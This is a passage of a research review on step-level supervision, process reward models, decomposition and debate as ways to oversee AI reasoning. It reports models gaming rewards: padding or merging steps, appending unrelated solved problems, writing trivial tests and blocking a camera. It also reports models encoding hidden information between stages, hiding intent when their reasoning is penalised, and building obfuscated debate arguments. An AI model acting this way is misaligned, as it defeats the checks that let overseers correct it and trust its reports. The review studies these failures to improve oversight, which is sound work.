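An intermediate check shortens the distance, because evidence about a step then has to last only until the next check. For a 300-step task with η = 0.9, two checks at steps 100 and 200 would bring every step within the horizon. Emadi proves that even spacing is best in the worst case if the evidence fades at a constant rate, and that otherwise the checks should be closer together where it fades faster. Developers may therefore be able to use step-level supervision without labelling every step. But the number of checks has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the task to keep the amount of data from growing exponentially.

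Emadi tested these predictions on artificial chains with ten states and a chosen value of η. The evidence faded as predicted, and accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell to chance at or before the critical horizon. These results confirm the mathematics but don't establish how quickly evidence fades in a language model's reasoning. Emadi leaves methods for estimating η from data to future work, and the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 shows how much its value matters.

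Developers who collect step labels have to decide how to combine them into a reward. If each step is correct 99% of the time, a 100-step solution has 99 correct steps on average but only a 37% chance of having no errors. A model trained to maximise the number of correct steps may therefore produce many solutions that are almost right. Emadi found that 8 of 50 solutions to grade-school problems scored at least 0.80 for their steps but had a wrong final answer. Rewarding only flawless solutions would avoid this mismatch, but it gives a weak model little to learn from. At 95% accuracy per step, the learning signal for a 100-step solution is about 0.6% as strong as it is when rewarding the number of correct steps. Emadi suggests rewarding the number of correct steps at first and gradually moving towards rewarding only flawless solutions.

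### Why both results can hold

The two papers seem to disagree about whether outcomes are enough. Emadi attributes the difference to coverage, which can get exponentially worse as reasoning gets longer. When that happens, the guarantee by Jia and colleagues no longer keeps the data requirement polynomial, which agrees with their remark about states that contain the whole text.

But coverage can't be the whole explanation. In the example with on-track and off-track solutions, both states soon become common in the data, so coverage is good. A developer still learns almost nothing from outcomes about a step taken 50 steps earlier, because that step hardly affects the outcome. For the same reason, the developer can predict how well a policy will do without knowing whether the step was right, and Jia and colleagues guarantee only this prediction.

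Training on outcomes may therefore be enough to teach a model to reach right answers, if the data cover what it will do. But an overseer who wants to know whether a step is wrong may still need step-level evidence. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar difference in practice, where the PRM better at picking correct answers was worse at finding wrong steps.

Decomposition might improve coverage because many problems can share a subquestion, such as how many of the next 14 days are weekdays. A model that answers it in a separate context reads nearly the same short question each time, whereas in a chain of thought the same calculation follows different text in every problem. Neither paper tests this idea, and decomposition would help in this way only if subquestions do recur.

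### Guarantees for a human reviewer

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives error bounds that don't require independent checks. In its main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser has a complete list of requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with fixed records. The organiser questions only one model, whereas in debate two models argue against each other.

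If the list has J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correctly executed check finds the problem with probability at least 1/J. A false claim therefore passes with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J. But the organiser may misread the records. If they carry out each check correctly with probability at least c, the chance that a false claim passes a round is at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

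The organiser keeps an evidence score that starts at 1 and divides it by q̄ after every passed check. They accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ and reject it if any check fails or they run out of rounds. The probability of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the model answers. A true claim can still fail if the model gives an inadequate answer or the organiser makes a mistake. If the model answers adequately with probability at least a in each round, a true claim passes K rounds with probability at least (ac)ᴷ.

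A review can therefore be too short or too long. In one numerical example, the goal is to accept at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones. A correct check catches a false claim at least 80% of the time, and the reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points per round. The bounds guarantee both targets for reviews of 2 to 11 rounds. One round is too few to guarantee that enough false claims are rejected, and 12 are too many to guarantee that enough true ones are accepted.

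Random checks work well only if each one has a good chance of exposing a false claim. If the schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, even a perfect organiser needs 299 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting it to 5%. Checking all 100 would be quicker. A random check of a matrix product is much more likely to expose an error. To test whether AB = C, a reviewer can choose a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, this exposes the error at least half the time, however large the matrices are, so five perfect checks reduce the chance of accepting it to about 3%.

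The paper uses this test to compare several small checks with one large one. With the same total effort, five random checks have a false-acceptance bound of 3.3%, within the target of 5%, while multiplying the matrices directly has a bound of 6.2%. These figures depend on how demanding each check is assumed to be. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, its bound falls to 3.4%, which also meets the target. The paper's simulations involved no people, so the reliability of human reviewers is also an assumption.

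The rounds need not be independent, because the bounds must hold after any earlier exchange. Mistakes shared across rounds can still make the bounds wrong. An organiser who misunderstands the format of the records will misread them every time, so the true value of c is lower than an average over many organisers would suggest. For many questions, nobody can justify a value of q. The medical advice in Cotra's example, unlike a schedule, has no complete list of requirements to draw from.

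### A million steps without an error

Voting on very small pieces of the work can keep errors out before anyone reviews it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models that had to produce the whole solution themselves almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

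The researchers' system, MAKER, uses separate calls to a language model for each move. Each call receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next call. The moves form a chain, as in a chain of thought, but each call has its own short context, as in factored decomposition. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the researchers added disks.

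For each move, MAKER keeps sampling answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. Let p be the probability that a single call is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong calls give the same answer. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

if calls err independently. Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a flawless solution. The results for 20 disks are:

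| Required lead | 1% error per call | 0.1% error per call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 2 votes | Almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | Over 99.9% |

At a 1% error rate, adding one vote to the required lead allows a task about 99 times as long with the same chance of success. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total cost grows in proportion to s ln s.

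This depends on keeping the pieces small. If each call had to make 100 moves with the same 1% error rate per move, only 37% of samples would be entirely correct, and the formula gives a cost about 2.7 times as high. With 1,000 moves per call, the cost would be about 23,000 times as high, because almost no samples would be entirely correct.

Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because they estimated it would be the cheapest of the commercial models they compared. With a required lead of three votes, it solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

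The system also discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding these answers helped mainly by reducing shared errors, in which separate votes are wrong on the same move. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Without strict filtering, this happened considerably more often, and even with it, one move took 18 rounds to settle. The problem did not show up in a preliminary test, in which the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times.

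Towers of Hanoi is a favourable case for decomposition. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model did not have to work out how to divide the task. The position of the disks gives each call all the information it needs about earlier moves. Each step has one correct answer under the strategy, so votes are easy to compare. The researchers could also calculate the correct moves in advance, and they used them to measure the error rate and choose the required lead. Recomposition required no judgement because the solution is just the list of moves.

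None of this holds for the stock question until someone notices the difference between trading days and calendar days. If 60% of samples overlook it and all give the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 23%. Voting makes the more common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is right. Meyerson and colleagues similarly require that no wrong answer to a step be more likely than the correct one.

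They distinguish carrying out a plan, which they tested, from coming up with one. They leave open whether some important problems have no suitable way to split them up, or have one that would take too much computation to find. In preliminary experiments, they had models propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, which people already have a standard step-by-step procedure for.

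## What happens when a model is trained against the checks

A checker that works well for choosing among a model's answers can fail as a reward for training that model. When the checker is only used to choose, a wrong answer that it would score highly does harm only if the model happens to produce it. Training makes the model produce more of whatever the checker scores highly, including those wrong answers.

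Suppose one solution in 10,000 fools the checker. If the overseer picks the best of eight solutions, the chance that at least one of them fools the checker is about 0.08%. A training run samples far more solutions. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used 17,000 problems with 16 solutions each, or 272,000 solutions per pass through the data. About 27 of these would fool the checker.

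The training method can then amplify them. Like TIPS, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, compares each solution's reward r with the average r̄ of its group, but it also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation σ. This gives the solution's advantage:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

If one of 16 solutions is wrong but passes the check, and it gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, its advantage is 3.9 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.26. Training reinforces a rewarded solution more strongly when fewer solutions in its group are rewarded, whether or not the solution is correct.

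### How models game step rewards

Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PRMs that judge each step and then give a yes-or-no verdict on the answer. At first, the reward depended only on this verdict. The model learned to attempt the problem, give a wrong answer and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. One problem asked how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer is 204, but the model answered 2.5, then multiplied a matrix by −1/2, and received the full reward. With PRMs, rewards reached their maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on competition problems fell almost to zero. With an outcome reward model, the same failure came after about 400 training steps.

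Format rules stopped the model from appending solved problems. A response received no reward unless it contained exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. Rewards that included step scores still caused other issues.

One such reward combined the share of accepted steps with the verdict:

R = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

Here the PRM accepts k of n steps, and y is 1 if its verdict is yes and 0 if no. A wrong solution with three accepted steps and one rejected step earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the model splits the three accepted steps into 19 accepted lines, this rises to 0.4 × 19/20 = 0.38, although the mathematics is no better.

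Solutions got longer during training. One problem asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. After 80 training steps, the model solved it in 19 steps. After 270, it took 39, one of which only stated that 97 was another number in the same base. Both solutions reached the correct answer, 70, but an overseer would have had about twice as many steps to read in the second. The researchers compared four ways of using the PRM's judgements, and the one used in this training run gave the lowest accuracy.

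Another reward, taken from earlier work, had the opposite effect. In a solution of n steps, each accepted step earned 1/n and each rejected step −1/n, so each step of a flawless ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a flawless one-step solution earned 1. The method compared each step's reward with the average across all solutions to the problem. With one solution of each length, the average step earns 0.18, which puts every step of the ten-step solution below average. The model learned to put its whole solution into one step, and the step score could no longer show where an error was.

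A model can also avoid errors by saying very little. A line that restates the question isn't false, so it can score well under a PRM that checks only for errors. If the reward is the lowest step score, five such lines scored at 0.95 earn more than a real attempt with one doubtful step scored at 0.60. In Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues' *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a small model trained on very hard problems earned PRM rewards above 0.9 while its accuracy stayed below 4%. One of the PRMs encouraged short text with too little content to be wrong.

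Lightman and colleagues' neutral label can in principle identify such lines, but they counted neutral steps as positive in their main results. That matters little when choosing among solutions a generator has already written, since most of them attempt an answer. In training, though, the model could fill its solutions with neutral steps without being marked down.

### Checking steps but rewarding the verdict

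Rahman and colleagues got their best results on the full set of tests from a reward that contained no step scores. They also trained their PRMs without known answers. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was correct. The researchers then used one check that agreed with the majority on every step as a training example.

The resulting PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for a PRM whose training checks had access to the correct answers. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the correct answer misled the checking model, which tended to accept flawed steps when a solution's final answer was right and reject sound steps when it was wrong. On 788 steps, the majority vote matched the researchers' hand labels 89% of the time, and a single check matched them 76% of the time.

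Voting among several checks is promising for tasks without an answer key, though it can't correct mistakes that most of the checks share. The model that checked the steps was larger than the one that wrote the solutions, but voting also raised the ProcessBench score from 61.8 to 65.1 when both models had 14 billion parameters.

The researchers then compared rewards for training the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the format rules in place. The results are average accuracies on six mathematics tests.

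| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
| Correct final answer | 43.9% |
| PRM verdict, steps judged without reasons | 44.1% |
| PRM verdict, reasons written for each step | 47.4% |

Training a model with the PRM that wrote reasons gave better results than training with the answer key on all six tests. Two of the tests have only 30 problems each, and the difference on those was a single problem. But when the researchers averaged 16 sampled solutions per problem, the overall difference was still 3.7 points.

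The model in training received only one number per solution, so this is evidence that checking the steps improves the verdict, but it doesn't show that rewarding individual steps improves training. A model trained with a reward that did use step judgements was more accurate on three of the tests, with 44.0% compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. This reward cancelled the training signal for any step whose judgement disagreed with the result for the whole solution, so training did not discourage sound steps in failed solutions or encourage wrong steps in successful ones. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the solutions grew longer and longer. The PRM found few errors in these long solutions, so hardly any signals were cancelled. The paper does not specify how the penalties work.

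Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement directly. They treated the most common answer among 16 solutions as correct and rewarded the solutions that gave it. At first, accuracy kept up with that of training on known answers, but it collapsed after 150 steps, when the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Voting had worked for labelling because the model whose answers were counted was not rewarded for agreement.

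The researchers recognised these failures by comparing rewards with accuracy on problems whose answers they knew. Without those answers, an overseer could still notice solutions getting longer or shrinking to one step, but a rising reward would look like progress.

Some developers have avoided PRMs in large-scale training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts when developing DeepSeek-R1. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether an intermediate step was correct, since automatic labels might not be good enough and human labelling would not scale. They also expected a learned reward model to lead to reward hacking, and expected that retraining it would take more computation and complicate the process. They still considered PRMs useful for ranking solutions and guiding a search, but thought the benefit in reinforcement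 learning was too small to justify the extra computation.

*ScalePRM* partly answers the objection about labels, at least in mathematics. Its other results support DeepSeek's concerns. Models could add or merge steps because nobody had defined what counted as a step, and the researchers needed extra rules to stop models from exploiting the rewards.

### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

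When a model is rewarded for final answers, it learns nothing from a problem if all the solutions in a group are wrong, because they all earn 0 and every advantage is 0. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts will all fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

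Their method uses a PRM only for these problems. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training rewards the right ones as usual. If all the answers are right, there is nothing to correct. If all are wrong, the PRM's step scores take over. For each step j of solution i, VeriGate adds the scores of that step and all later ones:

cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ + rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … + rᵢ,Sᵢ

Here r is a step score and Sᵢ is the number of steps in the solution. The method then subtracts the average of these sums across the group and divides by their standard deviation to get an advantage for each step. A step therefore gets credit for good steps that follow it.

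The researchers also tested the parts of the method separately. The table shows average accuracy on six tests for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's sums, on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's sums, only when all answers are wrong | 27.8% |

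Restricting when step scores apply produced most of the improvement over using them everywhere. It added 16.7 points with the product and 6.1 points with the sums. Without the restriction, adding a correct-answer reward to every step score did not consistently help.

Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improved average accuracy by about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages of the relative gains on each test, and the gains in percentage points were 3.0 and 1.6. On one test of 30 problems, the larger model solved three instead of two, which counts as a gain of 50%. The smaller model reached 26.6% with a different version of GRPO that used no PRM, only 1.2 points less than with VeriGate.

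Still, a model can learn from step scores when it can't learn from outcomes. The researchers selected 2,969 problems that the small model still failed after a pass of ordinary training, then trained new copies on only those problems. The copy rewarded only for final answers averaged 14.9% on the six tests, while the VeriGate copy averaged 24.7%.

VeriGate also limits reward hacking, because correctness determines the reward again as soon as the model finds a correct answer. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if a stylistic trick multiplies all of a problem's sums by the same positive factor, or adds the same amount to all of them, the advantages don't change, so training doesn't reinforce the trick.

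Adding steps, however, changes some sums more than others. Suppose one solution has three steps and another splits the same argument into six, and every step scores 0.9. The first solution's sums are 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9. The second's are 5.4, 4.5, 3.6, 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9. The average of all nine is 2.7, so the first three steps of the longer solution get positive advantages and no step of the shorter one does. VeriGate may therefore encourage padding on the problems where it uses step scores. The researchers found that wrong solutions with high PRM scores tended to be longer than those with low scores, but they made this comparison for training on the product.

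To test for reward hacking, the researchers scored solutions with a second PRM not used in training. Solutions from the model trained on the product averaged 0.51 with the training PRM but only 0.03 with the second. VeriGate's averaged 0.20 and 0.14 respectively, which suggests that it exploited the training PRM's weaknesses less. But both models got fewer than 2% of the answers right in this test. In another comparison, on hard problems, accuracy stayed close to zero for every method.

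VeriGate still needs an answer key, because it has to know when every answer is wrong.

### Training a tree for its final answer

Developers who use subquestions have a similar choice. They can reward each subanswer for its own quality, as Wu and colleagues did with the summaries in their book trees, or train all the parts together to improve the final answer. Ought expected strong pressure towards the second option. A developer can start with parts that have clear roles, then adjust them all to raise the whole system's score. The score will almost always go up, but the parts gradually lose their separate meanings.

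In the stock question, one subquestion is how many of the next 14 calendar days the shop is open. The right subanswer is 10. Suppose the model that answers it and the recomposing model are trained together and rewarded only for the final answer. The first might learn to answer 5 and the second to double the number it receives. The final answers would be correct, but an overseer who checked the subanswer would reject it. Training could also produce a subanswer that looks right but that the recomposing model uses to mean something else. Passing subanswers as text doesn't prevent this, because two models can learn to use ordinary words or numbers as a code.

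Ought pointed out that research on images and language had also begun with structured systems, which end-to-end systems later overtook. It hoped that the structure of systems with separate parts could still be preserved, for example by an evaluator that checks whether each part has kept a clear role independent of the overall goal. A critic replied that developers would have little reason to add such an evaluator when end-to-end training would improve the results they care about.

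The critic suggested that modularity might survive for economic reasons instead. To control a robotic arm, a developer could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or combine a general vision network with a general movement network, using a shared way of representing objects. The second option may be much cheaper because many applications can share the cost of training each network. This argument is strongest when training costs more than running the system.

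Sharing parts between applications would also discourage developers from retraining a part for one of them, since the changed part might no longer work in the others. But the parts only have to be compatible with each other, and their shared representation of objects could be a list of numbers that no person can interpret. Modularity can therefore be useful without making a system easier to oversee.

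### Rewarding a step without its consequences

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove the incentive for one step to set up a reward for another. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that come later. With MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and the overseer's approval:

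- **Ordinary reinforcement learning:** rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …
- **MONA:** rₜ + aₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and aₜ is the overseer's judgement of how good the action looks, including its likely future effects. The overseer can think ahead, but the model's reward does not depend on what actually happens later. This applies the principle Uesato and colleagues described for an assistant that might otherwise learn to change its users' preferences.

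In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but the quality of its code did not keep up. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better at the intended task.

Adding approval to ordinary reinforcement learning may not be enough. Suppose a model first writes tests and then writes code, which earns 1 if it passes. Thorough tests get an approval of 0.6 and the code passes them half the time, while trivial tests get 0.2 and the code always passes. If the first step gets credit for both approval and later rewards, thorough tests are worth 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and trivial tests 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the first step gets credit only for approval, so the model learns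 to write thorough tests. In the second step, it still learns to write code that passes.

A second experiment, relevant to the concern about hidden codes, had a model review loan applications in two stages. The first stage was supposed to remove a sensitive attribute of the applicant, but the final reward partly depended on that attribute, so the model could get a higher reward by encoding it in the text it passed to the second stage. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to do this, while MONA removed the incentive.

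The third experiment used a grid in which an agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted it to push in only one, so a camera ended the task once it detected a box in the hole. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to block the camera's view and push in more boxes. With MONA, it did not, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and the overseer did not favour it.

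The overseer has to base approval on what they expect an action to lead to. If they waited to see the results and approved whatever had received the most reward, MONA would again reward actions for their later effects. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, so a model that can fool the overseer about one subanswer will still learn to do so.

A model trained with MONA can't learn a good long-term strategy from its results if the overseer doesn't see the value of the early steps. A chess player trained this way would not learn to sacrifice a piece for an attack ten moves later unless the overseer already approved of the sacrifice. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect MONA to perform worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in many cases where reward hacking isn't a problem. The size of the gap depends on how well the overseer can predict which steps will be useful.

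VeriGate credits each step with the scores of later steps, which is the opposite of what MONA does. When Agrawal and colleagues removed this credit, average accuracy fell from 27.8% to 25.3%. The drop suggests that ignoring later steps can lower performance even in short mathematical solutions. It doesn't measure how much MONA would lower performance, because the version without the credit still rewarded correct final answers on other problems.

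### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Training a model with step-level supervision rewards its chain of thought, and Korbak and colleagues warned that this can also make the chain of thought harder to monitor.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised signs of bad intentions in a model's reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued but the model hid its intent. The company advised developers not to apply strong optimisation pressure to the chains of thought of their most capable models. Training on step scores applies such pressure, even if the scores only measure mathematical errors. Penalising a stated plan to cheat would be more likely to teach concealment than penalising bad arithmetic, but a PRM may not distinguish between the two.

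In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The accompanying guidelines recommend that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI has since written in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

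Developers have sometimes exposed the reasoning to graders by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, this happened during part of the training of several OpenAI models and in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three Anthropic models. OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely.

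Redwood Research mostly agreed, but thought these tests could miss a rare effect. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of these, and the grader gave it a lower score each time, this would affect about one episode in 67,000, too few to show up in the average scores. Because the training run was so large, the model could still have learned to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood Research put the chance that the training had suppressed mentions of such goals or other worrying signs at perhaps 3%.

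Training that doesn't reward the chain of thought may do less damage to monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used for frontier models did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. However, OpenAI later reported a decline with GPT-6 Astra.

A developer can avoid some of the conflict by using step checks only to choose answers. But if they then train the model on the chosen solutions, as Uesato and colleagues did, the checks still affect its reasoning. Alternatively, the developer can reward the steps in the solution shown to the user and leave the reasoning before it ungraded. That reasoning might stay more informative, but the graded steps could be an explanation written after the model found its answer.

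Training puts similar pressure on subanswers, since a model can learn to write ones that appeal to the grader. But in a tree of subquestions, a grader can score a subanswer without seeing the reasoning that led to it, so a developer could reward every subanswer and still follow OpenAI's recommendation. This is impossible when the steps being rewarded are the chain of thought itself.

Factored decomposition also limits what a model can gain by omitting information, because later contexts can't use anything missing from the text they receive. The model could still encode the information in that text, as in the loan experiment, if training rewards it for what later contexts do. Rewarding each subanswer only for its own quality removes that incentive, but brings the loss in performance that comes with MONA.

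Hiding the reasoning from graders may not fully protect it in either method. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's outputs can also change its chain of thought, and suggests that this could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. Rewarding subanswers could therefore also make the reasoning behind them less informative. An overseer could still check a subanswer directly if the subquestion is small enough that the subanswer can be judged without that reasoning.

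## Errors that no single check reveals

Some subquestions may never become small enough to judge on their own, because the problem doesn't divide into independent pieces. A long argument that does divide can still contain a flaw that nobody can find, even though every piece looks sound. Both difficulties affect step-level supervision as well as decomposition.

### Problems that may not divide

Critics of factored cognition point out that businesses have for centuries had strong reasons to divide intellectual work, and still often do it badly. Suppose a lawyer drafts a contract for an owner who knows what the business needs. The critics expect that an owner also trained in law would write a better contract than the two of them together. The lawyer and the owner may never discuss an important clause if the lawyer doesn't know that it matters to the business and the owner doesn't know that the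 law is relevant.

An engineer who had designed devices with lasers and programmable chips gave a similar account. A team of ten could design a better device than any member alone, but only because they constantly explained their work to each other. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was to change the algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem disappeared once someone asked what the users really needed. Someone given only the subquestion "How do we fix this laser?" could not have found either solution. The engineer thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with 100, each working a tenth of the time.

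Critics thought Ought's relay of ten-minute programming turns confirmed what companies already knew. Defenders reply that copies of a model, unlike employees, all pursue the same goal, so they have no office politics. They add that a developer can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, while a company has to train each new employee. The trees can also be far larger than any organisation. If each question has two subquestions, 100 rounds of iterated amplification approximate a tree with about 2¹⁰⁰ workers.

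The critics accept the point about procedures but doubt the other two. Most people in large organisations already mean well, and start-ups of about 20 people who broadly share a goal still have trouble coordinating. During the pandemic, one group of housemates who trusted each other spent hours every week negotiating rules about infection risk. The negotiations ended when they agreed that anyone could take a risk by paying the house a fixed price for it. They had struggled to find out how bad a risk was for the others, and copies of a model working in separate contexts would have the same difficulty. As for size, organisations seem to coordinate worse as they grow.

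This evidence counts against isolation more than against decomposition. Large companies divide work and do things that no individual could. But their employees share a lot of context, and some do large parts of the work themselves, which factored cognition rules out.

The two sides also have different standards for success. The critics agree that production lines divide work well, but they have in mind a method that must work for every problem involved in making AI safe. A single subproblem that people can't divide without missing something important could spoil the result. Christiano and colleagues assume only that several coordinated copies do better than one, so a problem that doesn't divide would limit progress without undoing earlier gains. In practice, an overseer would find such a problem hard to recognise, since its subanswers may all be correct.

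Even the critics are more optimistic about mathematics than about work that involves the real world. A mathematician can use a lemma without knowing its proof, because the statement of the lemma contains everything that matters. No description of a laser's state is complete in this way. Either method may therefore work less well elsewhere than results from mathematics suggest.

Large trees may also favour persuasive errors. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores its subquestion and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the reply is convincing, the workers above pass it on. Among millions of replies, the most persuasive will get furthest up the tree, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if every worker is honest, because each sees only one plausible message. Regular experiments would help to stop such messages, but they aren't possible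 for many questions.

Step-level supervision avoids part of this problem because a model writing a chain of thought doesn't have to find separable parts. Halfway through its work on the laser, it can notice that a different algorithm would solve the problem. But the checker then has to know enough about the whole device to judge whether that is right, so the difficulty moves from the model to the checker. If the model never thinks of the algorithm, it may plan an unnecessary repair without making an error in any step. Every step would then get a positive label, because the labels assess only the steps the model wrote.

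### Dividing the expertise instead of the question

Even when a question can't be split into subquestions, it may be possible to split the expertise needed to answer it among several people. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider multiple-choice questions that are too broad for any single expert. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still know that the problem is not heart disease. A statement that an option is wrong is called a complementary label.

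For each question, an evaluator picks one of the K options at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it is correct. Usually the specialist says no. The evaluator then counts how often the model avoided the rejected option. A model can avoid that option and still be wrong, so this share, q, is higher than the model's accuracy, A. The correction is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a wrong answer matches the rejected option only a third of the time. A model that avoids the rejected option 90% of the time, and so picks it 10% of the time, therefore has an estimated error rate of 30% and an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

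Complementary labels contain less information than correct answers, so the evaluator needs (1 + (K − 2)/A)n of them to match the precision of n correct answers, or about 3.9 times as many in this example. Yin and colleagues report that the method worked on common language-model benchmarks and on questions from finance and medicine. They also used the estimates instead of ordinary accuracy in an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents' performance improved.

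An overseer can learn from the estimate how often a model is right, but not which answers are wrong. The estimate also requires a list of options with exactly one correct answer, and specialists who can each reliably judge their own option. With such specialists, an evaluator could find the correct answer by asking all K of them. The method therefore mainly saves experts' time, and doesn't extend to questions that the experts could not settle together.

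### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that can arise even when a question divides neatly. They were testing debate, in which two debaters defend different answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. People played all the roles and argued about physics problems. In the structured version, each debater broke an argument into smaller claims, and the debate continued with one of these until the judge could settle it. Dishonest debaters could often construct arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, although the researchers had hoped that the honest debater could always lead the judge to the opponent's mistake.

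In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which. For example, a quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without finding any of its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't identify a false one without finding a factor, and that can be impossible in practice.

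Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that uses only logic. To defend a claim X, the debater picks a statement Y that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. If Y is true, then X is true.
2. If claim 1 is true, then X is true.

Together, claims 1 and 2 imply X. If X is true, both claims are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false: claim 1 if Y is true, and claim 2 if Y is false. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, with a new statement in place of Y each time. After seven rounds the argument has 128 claims. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

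Now suppose that an argument has 100 steps, that its conclusion depends on all of them, and that one is wrong. Checking a random step finds the flaw 1% of the time. Checking ten different steps finds it 10% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires 95 checks. A PRM that can't tell the steps apart would be right to score each of them at 0.99, since 99 of the 100 are sound. But it may give the same scores to a sound argument that it finds equally difficult:

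| | Sound argument | Argument with one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Score of every step | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Lowest step score | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Product of step scores | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Chance that one random check finds no flaw | 100% | 99% |
| Chance that ten random checks find no flaw | 100% | 90% |

No rule for combining these scores can distinguish the two arguments. Both pass if the overseer accepts a product of 0.37, and both fail if the overseer requires a higher one.

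Searching down a tree doesn't help a debater who doesn't know where the flaw is, either. With 128 steps arranged in seven levels of two branches, a debater who knows the flaw's location can reach it in seven choices, but one who doesn't has to guess at every branch. The chance of guessing right all seven times is 1 in 128, which is no better than checking a random step. OmegaPRM's binary search avoided this guessing only because it could compare continuations with a known answer.

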